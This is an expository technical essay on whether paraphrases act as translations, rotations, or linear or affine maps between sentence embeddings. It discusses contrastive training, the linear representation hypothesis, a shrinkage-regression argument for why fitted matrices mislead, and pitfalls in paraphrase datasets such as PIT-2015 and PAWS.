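# Are Paraphrases Linear or Affine Maps Between Sentence Embeddings?

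## Sentence embeddings, paraphrases and the maps between them

A sentence embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a model assigns to a sentence. Software for semantic search and clustering compares these vectors instead of the words, so a good embedding should depend on what a sentence means more than on how somebody phrased it. Paraphrases are the natural test. Take "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge", an example from Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, and three ways to rewrite it:

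- The new bridge was constructed by Wonderworks Ltd.
- Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge.
- It was Wonderworks Ltd. that built the new bridge.

A model turns the four sentences into four vectors. These might coincide, or they might differ by a displacement that stays the same whether the rewritten sentence is about cats or tax law. They might also scatter with no pattern that carries over from one sentence to the next. Distinguishing these cases takes some care, partly because training already pushes the models towards one of them.

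### From tokens to one vector

The encoder is the model that turns a sentence into its embedding. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then computes a vector for each token based on the surrounding text, so "bridge" gets a different vector in a sentence about construction than in one about dentistry. Because longer sentences produce more token vectors, a step called pooling then combines them into one.

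Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried three ways of pooling token vectors: keeping only the vector of a special token at the start of the text, averaging all the vectors, and taking the largest value in each coordinate. Averaging became their default and is still common. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes Romanian encoders that average the final token vectors of a text-generating model, and *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) treats the average, scaled to length one, as standard practice. Some encoders, such as F2LLM-v2-80M, the small model that Adeola (2026) studied in *Focus On Facts*, use the last token's vector instead.

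Scaling to length one means dividing the vector by its own length. Every embedding then lies on a sphere of radius one around the origin, and only its direction carries information. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, looks only at direction anyway:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so a higher cosine means a shorter distance.

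Cosine similarity has no fixed scale that holds across encoders. When Adeola retrained F2LLM on rewritten texts, the average cosine between contradictory sentences rose from 0.30 to 0.80. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore not evidence of paraphrase unless one knows how unrelated or contradictory sentences score on the same encoder.

### Why "nothing moves" is the expected answer

A network trained only to fill in missing words does not produce good sentence vectors. Reimers and Gurevych averaged the outputs of one such network, Google's BERT, and compared the cosines between the resulting vectors with human similarity ratings on seven test sets. The average rank correlation (times 100) was 54.81, lower than the 61.32 for averages of GloVe vectors, an older set with one fixed vector per word.

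Reimers and Gurevych addressed this by training the network further on pairs of sentences. Both sentences pass through the same network, and training adjusts its weights to meet one of three objectives. The first is to predict from the two embeddings whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second is to match the cosine of the two embeddings to a human similarity score. The third is to place a sentence closer to a related sentence than to an unrelated one by a set margin. Training a BERT of the same size on the first objective raised the correlation to 74.89. Reimers and Gurevych define "semantically meaningful" embeddings as ones in which similar sentences lie close together. This definition doesn't restrict the direction in which a paraphrase's embedding may differ from the original's.

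Later encoders mostly use contrastive training, which pulls paired texts together and pushes other texts apart; *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a practical guide, calls it the dominant recipe. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give the loss for a sentence with embedding h and a partner with embedding h⁺ in a batch of N pairs:

loss = −log [ exp(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(h, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

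The sum runs over the partners of all N sentences in the batch, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near partners from far ones. The loss is lower when a sentence is closer to its own partner than to the other sentences' partners.

Gao and colleagues judge the result by two quantities from earlier work on contrastive learning. Alignment is the average of ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² over paired sentences x and x⁺, where f is the encoder. Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings of all sentences spread over the sphere, so an encoder that maps every text to one point scores badly on it. Lower alignment is better, and it is zero exactly when the two sentences in every pair have the same embedding. If the pairs are paraphrases, the ideal map from a sentence's embedding to its paraphrase's embedding is therefore the identity.

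The pairs need not be paraphrases, though. One variant of SimCSE pairs each sentence with itself, passing it through the network twice with different random units switched off. For another variant, Gao and colleagues compared several labelled datasets and found that entailment pairs worked better than duplicate questions from Quora or machine-made paraphrases. A sentence can entail another that leaves out half its content. Training on entailment pairs pulls the embeddings of two such sentences together, so a small distance between embeddings may reflect a looser relation than having the same meaning.

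Adeola's measurements suggest that, in practice, wording still moves the vector a good deal. For each of 8,327 test passages, a language model wrote a longer version with the same facts and a near-copy with one fact changed, for instance beryllium in place of magnesium. Before retraining, the encoder F2LLM gave the faithful rewrite an average cosine of 0.827 with the original and the false near-copy 0.992. The rewrite's squared distance from the original was about twenty times the near-copy's. Length accounts for part of this gap, since the rewrites averaged 574 words against 116 for the originals, and the gap was widest where the text had grown most. But it persisted in the quarter of cases with the least expansion. Retraining raised the rewrites' average cosine to 0.982, but even then only 29% of them were closer to the original than the near-copy was. These results come from long, wordy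 rewrites and a single small encoder, so the figures may not carry over to short sentences. They do show that paraphrasing can move the vector, and a map could in principle describe that movement.

### Where the idea of a rule came from

The expectation that such movement follows a simple rule comes from word vectors. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Tomas Mikolov and colleagues described a finding from slightly earlier work that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". Although the vectors weren't trained to do this, the four points form a rough parallelogram, as if adding one fixed vector could turn any male word into its female counterpart.

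Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, later proved why the parallelogram appears in vectors that encode how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. The proof contains explicit error terms, which are small when, for example, "king" occurs in much the same contexts as "man" and "royal" together. They call this relation a paraphrase, using the term in their own sense of one word standing in for a set of words. The result is about counts of neighbouring words, so sentence encoders would need a separate argument.

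The original evidence is also weaker than its fame suggests. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that researchers normally exclude an analogy's three given words from the possible answers. Without that rule, adding the difference between "debugging" and "debug" to "scream" tends to give a vector nearest to "scream" itself, rather than "screaming". Across Linzen's test set, the starting word was the nearest 93% of the time. For plurals, picking the starting word's nearest neighbour, without adding any difference, gave the right answer in 70% of cases.

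Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, applied the test to sentences and found the same problem. Many of their items change the meaning (a capital for its country, a word for its opposite), but some are close to paraphrase, such as "The man from Egypt" becoming "The Egyptian man". On the items they built from word analogies, a base-sized Sentence-BERT model found the right fourth sentence 51% of the time when the three given sentences were excluded as answers, and 10% when they were allowed. Zhu and de Melo suspect that the difference between the first two sentences is usually so small that the test effectively measures closeness to the third. Averages of GloVe vectors did better, at 82% and 41%, which is not very surprising. When two sentences of n words differ in one word, their averages differ by the difference between the two word vectors divided by n, so the word analogy carries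 over to the sentences.

### Four kinds of map

"A simple rule" can mean several things, which are easier to tell apart in two dimensions. We can picture the embeddings as dots on a rubber sheet, with the origin marked on the table underneath.

A translation, x to x + t, moves every dot by the same arrow t, so the whole sheet slides without turning. The king and queen example uses this rule.

An orthogonal map turns the sheet about the origin, or flips it over, or both. All lengths and angles stay as they were.

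A linear map, x to Ax, multiplies every embedding by the same matrix A. In two dimensions, it can rotate, flip or slant the plane, stretch it in one direction and squeeze it in another, or flatten it onto a line. The origin always stays fixed. Orthogonal maps are the linear maps that preserve lengths.

An affine map takes x to Ax + t, applying a linear map A and then adding a fixed vector t. All the other maps here are special cases of it. So is the identity, where A is the identity matrix and t = 0, so a well-fitting affine map does not by itself show that paraphrasing changes the embedding.

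Cosine measures angles at the origin, so a map that moves the origin can change it. Whitaker, Newman-Griffis and colleagues (2019) applied rotations, reflections and translations to three sets of word vectors in *Characterizing the impact of geometric properties of word embeddings on task performance*. Rotations and reflections did no harm, but translations affected results on the tests that rely on cosine. Translations have another problem when embeddings are scaled to length one. If x and x + t both have length one, then x·t = −‖t‖²/2. For a given nonzero t, at most two points of the unit circle satisfy this in two dimensions, and in higher dimensions the solutions form a slice of the sphere. A single translation can therefore be exact only for sentences whose embeddings lie on that slice. Orthogonal maps avoid this problem because they map the sphere onto itself.

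### Three claims that sound alike

"Paraphrases are affine maps" may stand for any of three claims:

- (a) One global map takes any sentence to its paraphrase.
- (b) Each kind of directed rewrite has its own map. A directed rewrite has a before and an after, such as active to passive or plain to polite.
- (c) The paraphrases of one sentence form a flat cloud, meaning that their embeddings lie close to a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface.

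*LAG-XAI* (2026), a published example of claim (a), fits one 768-by-768 matrix and one translation to paraphrased tweets. Taken literally, however, the claim is odd, because paraphrase is the wrong sort of relation for a map. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis define it as entailment in both directions, which makes it symmetric. It is also one-to-many, whereas a map gives one output for each input. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, writes that people can express the same thought in "virtually infinite ways".

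The two properties together leave almost nothing of the literal claim. Let a, b and c be the embeddings of three sentences that all paraphrase one another, and let T be the supposed map. Since T takes a sentence to its paraphrase, T(a) must equal b, but it must equal c as well, so b = c. Starting from b, T(b) must equal both a and c, so a = c. All three embeddings coincide and T leaves them where they are. Symmetry alone already rules out a translation: going there and back adds 2t, and this returns to the start only if t = 0. (A reflection would pass that test, since doing it twice undoes it.)

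Paraphrases in real data are less strict. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis say that paraphrases convey "almost" the same information, and the third bridge sentence in their survey, which uses "constructor", leaves open whether the bridge was finished. Wahle gives the pair "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick". The first entails the second, but the second entails the first only where the context makes clear which dog the speaker means. Claim (a) can therefore hold only statistically, in that a fitted map can approximate the average position of the paraphrases in a particular dataset. If that dataset always lists the original first and a longer or more formal rewrite second, the map may pick up the change in length or formality, which is claim (b).

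Claim (b) avoids the contradiction. Going from plain to polite is a different operation from going back, so the map need not be its own inverse and can include a nonzero shift. The one-to-many problem is smaller but remains, because a request has more than one polite version.

Claim (c) involves no map, but (b) implies it. If each of a handful of rewrite types adds its own fixed vector, then every rewrite of a sentence lies on a flat surface through the original, and the surfaces for different sentences are parallel. But (c) does not imply (b), because the rewrites of each sentence could lie on a flat surface with its own orientation, and then no shift learned on one sentence would work on the next.

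Recent work on sentence embeddings looks for shared directions, and *Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings* (Tehenan, 2025) offers a method for finding interpretable ones. The linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions or linear subspaces, bears most directly on (b). Politeness is plausibly such a concept, but being a paraphrase is a relation between two sentences, so no single sentence has more or less of it.

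## What the linear representation hypothesis predicts for a rewrite

If politeness is a direction in a model's vector space, making a request more polite should move its embedding along that direction. How much this predicts depends on the meaning of "direction", which researchers have used in several senses. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three of these senses in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* and worked out how they are related.

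### Subspace, measurement and intervention

They consider a language model that predicts the next token of a text, and for simplicity they treat tokens as whole words. The model maps the text so far, x, to a vector λ(x), and has a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), so words whose vectors have a larger inner product with λ(x) are more likely to come next.

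A concept, for Park and colleagues, is anything about the output that can change in isolation, such as whether a word is English or French, or whether it refers to a man or a woman. Two outputs that differ in one concept only, such as "king" and "queen", form a counterfactual pair. The hypothesis then has three versions:

- Subspace: the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on all point the same way.
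- Measurement: a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of λ(x), gives the log-odds of one value of the concept against the other.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to λ(x) changes this concept and leaves the others alone.

Getting from the subspace version to measurement takes one line. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ(x)·[γ("queen") − γ("king")]

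because the normalising constant cancels. If every male-to-female difference is a positive multiple of one vector g, the log-odds equal α λ(x)·g, where α depends on the word pair but g does not. Intervention needs a matching definition for texts. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" should differ along the same direction as other such pairs, and adding a vector in that direction then makes female words likelier without changing the odds for unrelated concepts.

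Park and colleagues tested the subspace version on 27 concepts in Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. They compared each word pair's difference with the average difference of the concept's other pairs. For 26 concepts, the differences lined up much better than differences between random words. The exception was the step from a thing to one of its parts. One of the 26 is close to paraphrase because it pairs common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" with "terrible" (although "terrible" is also stronger).

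### The causal inner product

The angle between the politeness and formality directions does not reliably show whether they are separate, because training a language model does not fix the angles between its word vectors. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every text vector by the inverse of A's transpose generally changes those angles, but it leaves all the products λ(x)·γ(y) the same, so the model makes exactly the same predictions.

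Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, that respects what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Language and gender are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot make both changes at once. A causal inner product puts every pair of causally separable concepts at right angles, and they estimate one as

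⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary. The estimate assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uninformative about the value of a separable one. Even then some freedom remains, which they settle by convention.

After a change of coordinates that makes this inner product the ordinary one, a concept has the same direction among the words as among the texts. The three versions then use the same vector, which gives the common direction of the word pairs, the weights of the probe and the vector to add. For example, Park and colleagues computed the male-to-female direction from word pairs and added multiples of it to the model's vector for "Long live the". With a large enough multiple, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

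Most of the 27 directions were also nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. A LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, raises a similar objection.

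The freedom to choose coordinates also affects which maps are worth looking for. Suppose we replace every embedding x by Bx, where B is invertible. A rewrite that added t to every embedding now adds Bt, so it is still a translation. A rewrite that applied a rotation Q now applies BQB⁻¹, which usually isn't a rotation. So whether a rewrite is a translation depends only on the language model, but whether it is a rotation also depends on the choice of inner product. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all or none of the models that give the same probabilities.

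### From language models to sentence encoders

By the count of Lee and colleagues, 11 new papers used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 did in 2025. They distinguish a strong version (models represent all their features as directions), a weak version (they represent some features that way) and the causal version of Park and colleagues. The strong version has known counterexamples. The weak one is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". (*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family, whose members differ in which representations they count as the same.)

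Lee and colleagues sort the papers into eight types by how they use the hypothesis, including proofs, supporting examples, counterexamples and statistical tests. Many of the papers do none of these and instead assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool. Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should name one model, one place in the network, one feature and one dataset. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some matrix W and vector b predict it from the embedding e, as We + b, with an expected loss below a stated tolerance. This does not show whether the model uses the feature, which takes an intervention to test.

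Whether a linear probe finds a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified pieces as black or white with 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Similarly, an encoder might have no direction for "formal" but still have one for "written by a lawyer".

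The theory does not yet cover sentence encoders. The results of Park and colleagues apply to the last layer of a language model, where the model takes the dot product of the text's vector, λ(x), with each word's vector, γ(y). *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains why linear structure appears, but its explanation also applies to that layer. It assumes that a text and its next word share hidden yes-or-no concepts. Some texts leave a concept open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" does with the ruler's gender. If a model has learned the right odds for that concept, independent of the other concepts, λ(x)·[γ("queen") − γ("king")] must have the same value as for any other male–female pair. The differences must therefore be parallel, apart from components orthogonal to λ(x) for every such text. When the text settles the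 concept, the model has to push the probability of the wrong value towards zero. For a simplified version of that problem, Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, turns the differences towards one common direction.

The theory needs an extension even for words longer than one token. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, report that for most language models, single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary. They represent a word as an ordered sequence of token vectors, because "ad" and "mit" form "admit" in one order and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) in the other.

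A contrastively trained sentence encoder also has a softmax loss, but the alternatives are other sentences rather than words, so there is no list of word vectors from which to compute a causal inner product. The encoder may not need one, because its loss depends only on cosines between outputs of the same network. Rotating all the outputs preserves these cosines, but applying a general matrix does not. Ordinary angles between embeddings are therefore meaningful, and so is the claim that a rewrite is a rotation.

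Training on paraphrase pairs favours the identity map, so it should also shorten the directions that encode wording. An encoder built from a language model may well inherit a direction for politeness, but this extrapolates from the theory, and the paraphrase training may have removed most of that direction's length.

### One changed attribute, one shift

The clearest prediction comes from writing the embedding as a sum. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define linear representation this way:

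f(s) = z₁(s)a₁ + z₂(s)a₂ + … + z_m(s)a_m

Here s is a text, zᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in that text, and aᵢ is a fixed vector for that feature. Suppose feature p is politeness, with value 0 for plain and 1 for polite, and a rewrite changes nothing else. All the other terms cancel in the difference, leaving

f(s′) − f(s) = a_p

The hypothesis therefore predicts that the rewrite is a translation with t = a_p, the same for every sentence, and does not predict a rotation or a general matrix. Under a linear map A, the displacement would be (A − I)f(s), which generally depends on the sentence's other features.

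Even if the hypothesis is true, real rewrites will differ in how far they move an embedding. Politeness comes in degrees, and "Could you close the window?" is less of a change from "Close the window" than "I'd be so grateful if you could close the window" is. Park and colleagues' definition allows for this because it requires only that the differences be positive multiples of one vector. Xiong (2026) writes in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* that the vector encodes an attribute's direction and not its strength. The prediction then becomes f(s′) − f(s) = c(s)a_p, where c(s) is positive and may vary from sentence to sentence. Averaging over tokens can also make the size of the shift vary, since it dilutes a one-word change more in longer sentences.

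Polite requests also tend to be longer and are often questions. If the rewrite always changes length and sentence type in the same way, the shift is still constant, but its vector mixes politeness with those two features. If these changes vary from sentence to sentence, the shift varies too.

Scaling embeddings to length one also makes the same shift move different sentences differently. If x is an embedding of length one and t is a small shift, adding t and rescaling moves x by approximately t − (x·t)x. Rescaling removes the part of t that points along x, which varies between sentences. A smaller t reduces the absolute distortion, but the distortion relative to the size of t remains when t and x are far from perpendicular.

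A successful probe does not establish the shift. Even a probe that separates polite sentences from plain ones perfectly uses only one weighted sum of the coordinates, and the displacements could still scatter in every direction that leaves this sum unchanged. An encoder could also shift by exactly a_p for every polite rewrite while a linear probe for politeness made large errors. Garg and colleagues show that storing features as a sum is easier than reading them back with linear probes. If at most k of m features are active in any text, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly like k log(m/k) when any decoding method is allowed, and nearly like k² log(m/k) when the decoder has to be linear. Testing the shift therefore requires examining the differences between paired sentences.

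### Why a matrix can fit when no operation exists

In an undirected paraphrase pair, neither sentence is the original, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a shift between their embeddings. A linear map can still predict one embedding from the other better than the identity map does, and a simple model shows why.

Suppose the average embedding has been subtracted from all embeddings. Write those of two paraphrases as

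x = m + u and x′ = m + u′

where m comes from the shared meaning, and u and u′ come from the two wordings. Let m, u and u′ be uncorrelated, and let both wordings have the same covariance matrix S_u. In this model nothing turns x into x′. Somebody expressed the same meaning twice and happened to choose different words.

We can still look for the matrix A that minimises the average of ‖x′ − Ax‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives the usual least-squares condition, in which E stands for the average over pairs:

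A E[xxᵀ] = E[x′xᵀ]

On the right, all products involving u or u′ average to zero, leaving S_m, the covariance of the meanings. On the left, E[xxᵀ] = S_m + S_u. Therefore

A = S_m (S_m + S_u)⁻¹

This shrinkage map pulls embeddings towards their mean, most strongly along directions where the wording varies more than the meaning. This is regression to the mean, because an extreme value of x is probably extreme partly due to its wording, and the paraphrase will not share that part.

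In one dimension, suppose meaning contributes a variance of 0.7 and wording 0.3, for a total of 1. The best slope is 0.7, and this shrinkage map has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so it explains 0.49 of the variance. The identity map's error is u′ − u, which has a variance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so it explains 0.40. In general, if meaning accounts for a share r of the variance, the shrinkage map explains r² and the identity map 2r − 1, a gap of (1 − r)².

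| Share of variance due to meaning (r) | Best slope | Explained by the identity | Explained by the shrinkage map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.60 | 0.04 |

A negative value means that the identity does worse than predicting the mean embedding every time.

The gap is wider when directions differ in how much of their variance is due to wording. For two directions with equal total variance, one with r = 0.9 and the other with r = 0.2, the identity explains 10% of the overall variance and the shrinkage map explains 42.5%. Someone who saw only the fitted matrix might conclude that paraphrasing suppresses the second direction by 80%, although paraphrases vary along it as much as the originals do.

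The fitted map can also appear to contain a shift or a rotation. If the mean μ has not been subtracted, the best affine map is Ax + (I − A)μ, whose constant term is usually nonzero even though the embeddings have not moved on average. The average of x′ − x is a better measure of the shift. It is zero for these undirected pairs, and it equals t if a directed rewrite adds t on top of the wording noise. When meaning and wording vary along axes that do not line up, A is not symmetric, so splitting it into a rotation and a stretch produces some rotation.

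Under this model, the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which it scales its special directions, are real numbers between 0 and 1, and reversing the pairs gives the same A. If paraphrasing actually applied an invertible operation, such as a rotation, reversing the pairs would give the inverse map. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 0.7 in both directions, whereas the inverse of 0.7 is about 1.43. Noise makes both signs harder to detect in a small sample. Wording and meaning are also unlikely to be completely independent in real text, so a moderate departure from the pattern does not by itself show that there is a paraphrase operation.

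### Relations as affine maps inside language models

Other work supports the idea that one affine map might represent a whole relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", mostly in GPT-J, an open language model. They took the vector s for the subject, "Miles Davis", from an intermediate layer, and the vector o from which the model predicts "trumpet" in the last layer. The network between these layers is strongly non-linear, but they asked whether o ≈ Ws + b could approximate it with the same W and b for all subjects of a relation.

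To find W and b, they computed how o responds to small changes in s for eight examples and averaged the results. They also scaled W up by a constant, because the raw estimate understated the changes. They then checked whether the affine map gave the same top prediction as the full model on other subjects. It did so for a majority of subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. The identity and a plain translation did worse, so multiplying by W improved the predictions here. For the relation between a company and its CEO, none of the methods matched GPT-J's prediction more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

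*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that a matrix without the constant vector b handles relations between word forms nearly as well as the affine map. Merullo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that good affine maps tend to appear for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used affine probes trained on more data per relation and tested on held-out subjects. It concludes that the answer vectors are linearly encoded after all, most clearly about 50–80% of the way through the network. Some of the earlier failures may therefore reflect the fitting method.

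None of this carries over directly to paraphrase. The map for "plays the instrument" has to send every trumpeter to "trumpet", so it discards almost everything else about them. A matrix that shrinks most directions to nearly zero is a natural way to do that. A paraphrase map should preserve each sentence's meaning and keep distinct sentences distinct. The relation maps also go from one layer to another, where the coordinates may differ, whereas the embeddings of a sentence and its paraphrase come from the same layer of the same encoder.

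There is a more general reason for caution, which is that any smooth map looks affine from close up. If F is smooth and J is its matrix of derivatives at s₀, then

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance from s₀. The curve y = x², for instance, is close to the line y = 2x − 1 near x = 1. At x = 1.1 the line gives 1.20 instead of 1.21, but at x = 3 it gives 5 instead of 9. If all the test sentences are complaints about late trains, their embeddings may occupy such a small region that an affine map fits whatever the encoder does. A local fit therefore does not test the hypothesis. The eight examples of Hernandez and colleagues guard against this to some extent, because one map has to serve many different subjects, and the CEO relation shows that it can fail. For sentences, the corresponding test is to fit the map on one subject matter and apply it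 to a distant one.

### Findings that would count against it

Some features do not behave like directions. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, and numbers along a spiral. A recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) stored the position of a token in concentric layers.

The prediction of a constant shift fails when an encoder arranges concepts in a circle. Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius one. Moving to the next day is then a rotation by about 51 degrees. The displacement always has length 0.87, but its direction changes each time, and over the whole week the displacements sum to zero. A fitted translation would therefore be zero, while an orthogonal map would fit perfectly. Changing the day changes the meaning, but converting "3 pm in London"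 to "10 am in New York" does not, and that rewrite would also be a rotation if an encoder stored clock times in a circle.

The circle is a counterexample to the claim that every feature is a single direction, but it fits a weaker version of the hypothesis that allows a feature to occupy a linear subspace. The circle lies in a plane, and a linear probe could recover both coordinates of the day. Other concepts need several dimensions without being curved. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent a feature such as being an animal as a vector, and a category with several values as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with corners. A rewrite that moves between two corners would still be a translation, but each pair of corners would have its own vector.

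For a rewrite with a clear contrast, such as plain to polite, the strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be displacements that agree in direction no more than those between random sentences. A shift that works for requests about windows but not for requests about invoices would also count against a shared direction, provided that the rewrites changed the same things in both sets. Displacements of different lengths along one line would not count against it, because the subspace version of the hypothesis allows them. The prediction concerns one attribute in one encoder, so negation or tense could still have its own direction even if the prediction fails for politeness.

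## Choosing the sentence pairs and the encoder

Testing for a constant shift, or any other map, requires a set of sentence pairs and an encoder. A bad choice of either can make a map appear where the encoder has none, or hide a real one, and careful fitting won't fix this.

### What counts as a paraphrase

*LAG-XAI* fits its map to PIT-2015, a corpus of 18,762 sentence pairs from Twitter. Xu, Callison-Burch and Dolan built the corpus by showing crowd workers one sentence about a trending topic and ten others on the same topic, and asking which of the ten had the same meaning as the first (*SemEval-2015 Task 1*). One pair that counts as a paraphrase is "Marriage equality law passed in Rhode Island" and "Congrats to Rhode Island becoming the 10th state to enact marriage equality". The second sentence adds a fact and a congratulation, so a map fitted to such pairs has to account for changes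 in content as well as wording.

PIT-2015 uses two scales that both run from 0 to 5. In the training and development sets, the label is the number of workers, out of five, who called the pair a paraphrase, and Xu and colleagues accept pairs with three or more votes. An expert also graded the similarity of the 972 test pairs. On the expert scale, a 3 means that some important information differs or is missing, and only a 4 or 5 counts as a paraphrase. *LAG-XAI* describes its labels as expert scores and counts pairs scoring 3 or more as paraphrases. This matches the recommended cutoff for votes, but on the expert scale it would accept pairs with important differences. *LAG-XAI* also treats every pair below 3 as a non-paraphrase, whereas Xu and colleagues discard pairs with two votes as debatable.

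Even the majority vote is lenient. On the test pairs, the expert agreed with only about 75% of the crowd's paraphrases. Agreement may be higher on the training pairs, because Xu and colleagues favoured topics with many paraphrases when selecting them.

Lan, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases*, found candidates through links instead. For their Twitter URL Corpus, they followed 22 English-language news accounts, gathered tweets that shared a link, and had crowd workers label 51,524 pairs. The headline "Samsung halts production of its Galaxy Note 7 as battery problems linger" has this paraphrase:

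- SAMSUNG HALTS PRODUCTS OF GALAXY NOTE 7. THE BATTERIES ARE \*STILL\* EXPLODING.

Only about a fifth of the pairs in Lan and colleagues' benchmark are paraphrases, so a shared link alone is weak evidence that two sentences mean the same thing. The paraphrases are also loose. In a sample of 100, Lan and colleagues counted an average of 0.79 elaborations per pair, meaning places where one sentence gives more information than the other. Their automatic method can collect over 30,000 more paraphrases a month, but about 30% of those are wrong, so it matters whether a study used the human labels.

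In *Improving Large-scale Paraphrase Acquisition and Generation*, Dou, Jiang and Xu (2022) introduce a corpus of 130,000 sentence pairs to address quality problems in the earlier Twitter datasets. They argue that recognising paraphrases and generating them need separate definitions of a paraphrase. Fitting a map is arguably closer to generation, because the map has to produce the paraphrase's embedding, so labels meant for recognition may be too loose.

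PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) has nearly the opposite problem, because its 108,463 pairs share almost all their words, whether or not they share a meaning. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are a non-paraphrase pair. The paraphrases often differ by a change as slight as moving "in 1953" to the front of the sentence. If such a change barely moves the embedding, there is almost no displacement to model, and the identity map will be hard to beat. PAWS is therefore more useful for its non-paraphrases.

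Zhang and colleagues made many of these pairs by turning a sentence into a template. They tagged each word or phrase by type, such as adjective or location, and refilled the slots with the sentence's own words of the same type. In "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched", this swaps Jerry and Tom. On Wikipedia sentences, 88% of the swaps changed the meaning. PAWS includes an extra training set of 30,397 pairs made only by swapping.

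Templates can also produce paraphrases in bulk, for example by putting hundreds of companies and bridges into "X built Y" and "Y was built by X". This preserves the meaning, but every pair changes the same few words. With an encoder that averages word vectors, that alone would make the shift between embeddings nearly constant. Testing on new companies would not reveal this problem, so the test has to use new templates.

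Language models write more varied pairs than those in PAWS. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) use a collection of ChatGPT paraphrases in which "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" becomes "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it". Word overlap between the two sentences, measured as the cosine of their word counts, averaged 0.4 in this collection and 0.9 in PAWS. After filtering, they kept 11,456 items based on the ChatGPT collection and 1,737 based on PAWS.

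If a language model writes the paraphrases, the fitted map may describe the model's habits, such as always writing something longer, as in Adeola's study. Under the annotation guidelines of *ParaFusion* (2024), a large dataset written with a language model, annotators rate meaning, vocabulary, syntax and grammar separately, each from 1 to 5. Ratings like these can partly address the problem, because one can require a 5 for meaning and still choose pairs whose wording differs a lot. Checking the average change in length also takes only a minute.

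### Directed and undirected pairs

Most of these datasets don't contain a directed rewrite, yet a file has to list one sentence of each pair first. Suppose we enter each of N pairs in both orders. The average displacement is then

(1/2N) Σᵢ [(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)] = 0

The translation t that minimises the squared error is the mean embedding of the second column minus the mean embedding of the first. If the file lists every pair in both orders, the two means are equal, so t = 0 for any encoder. If it lists each pair in only one order, swapping the columns turns t into −t, although the sentences and their embeddings are the same. A nonzero translation on undirected pairs therefore reflects how somebody ordered the sentences within each pair.

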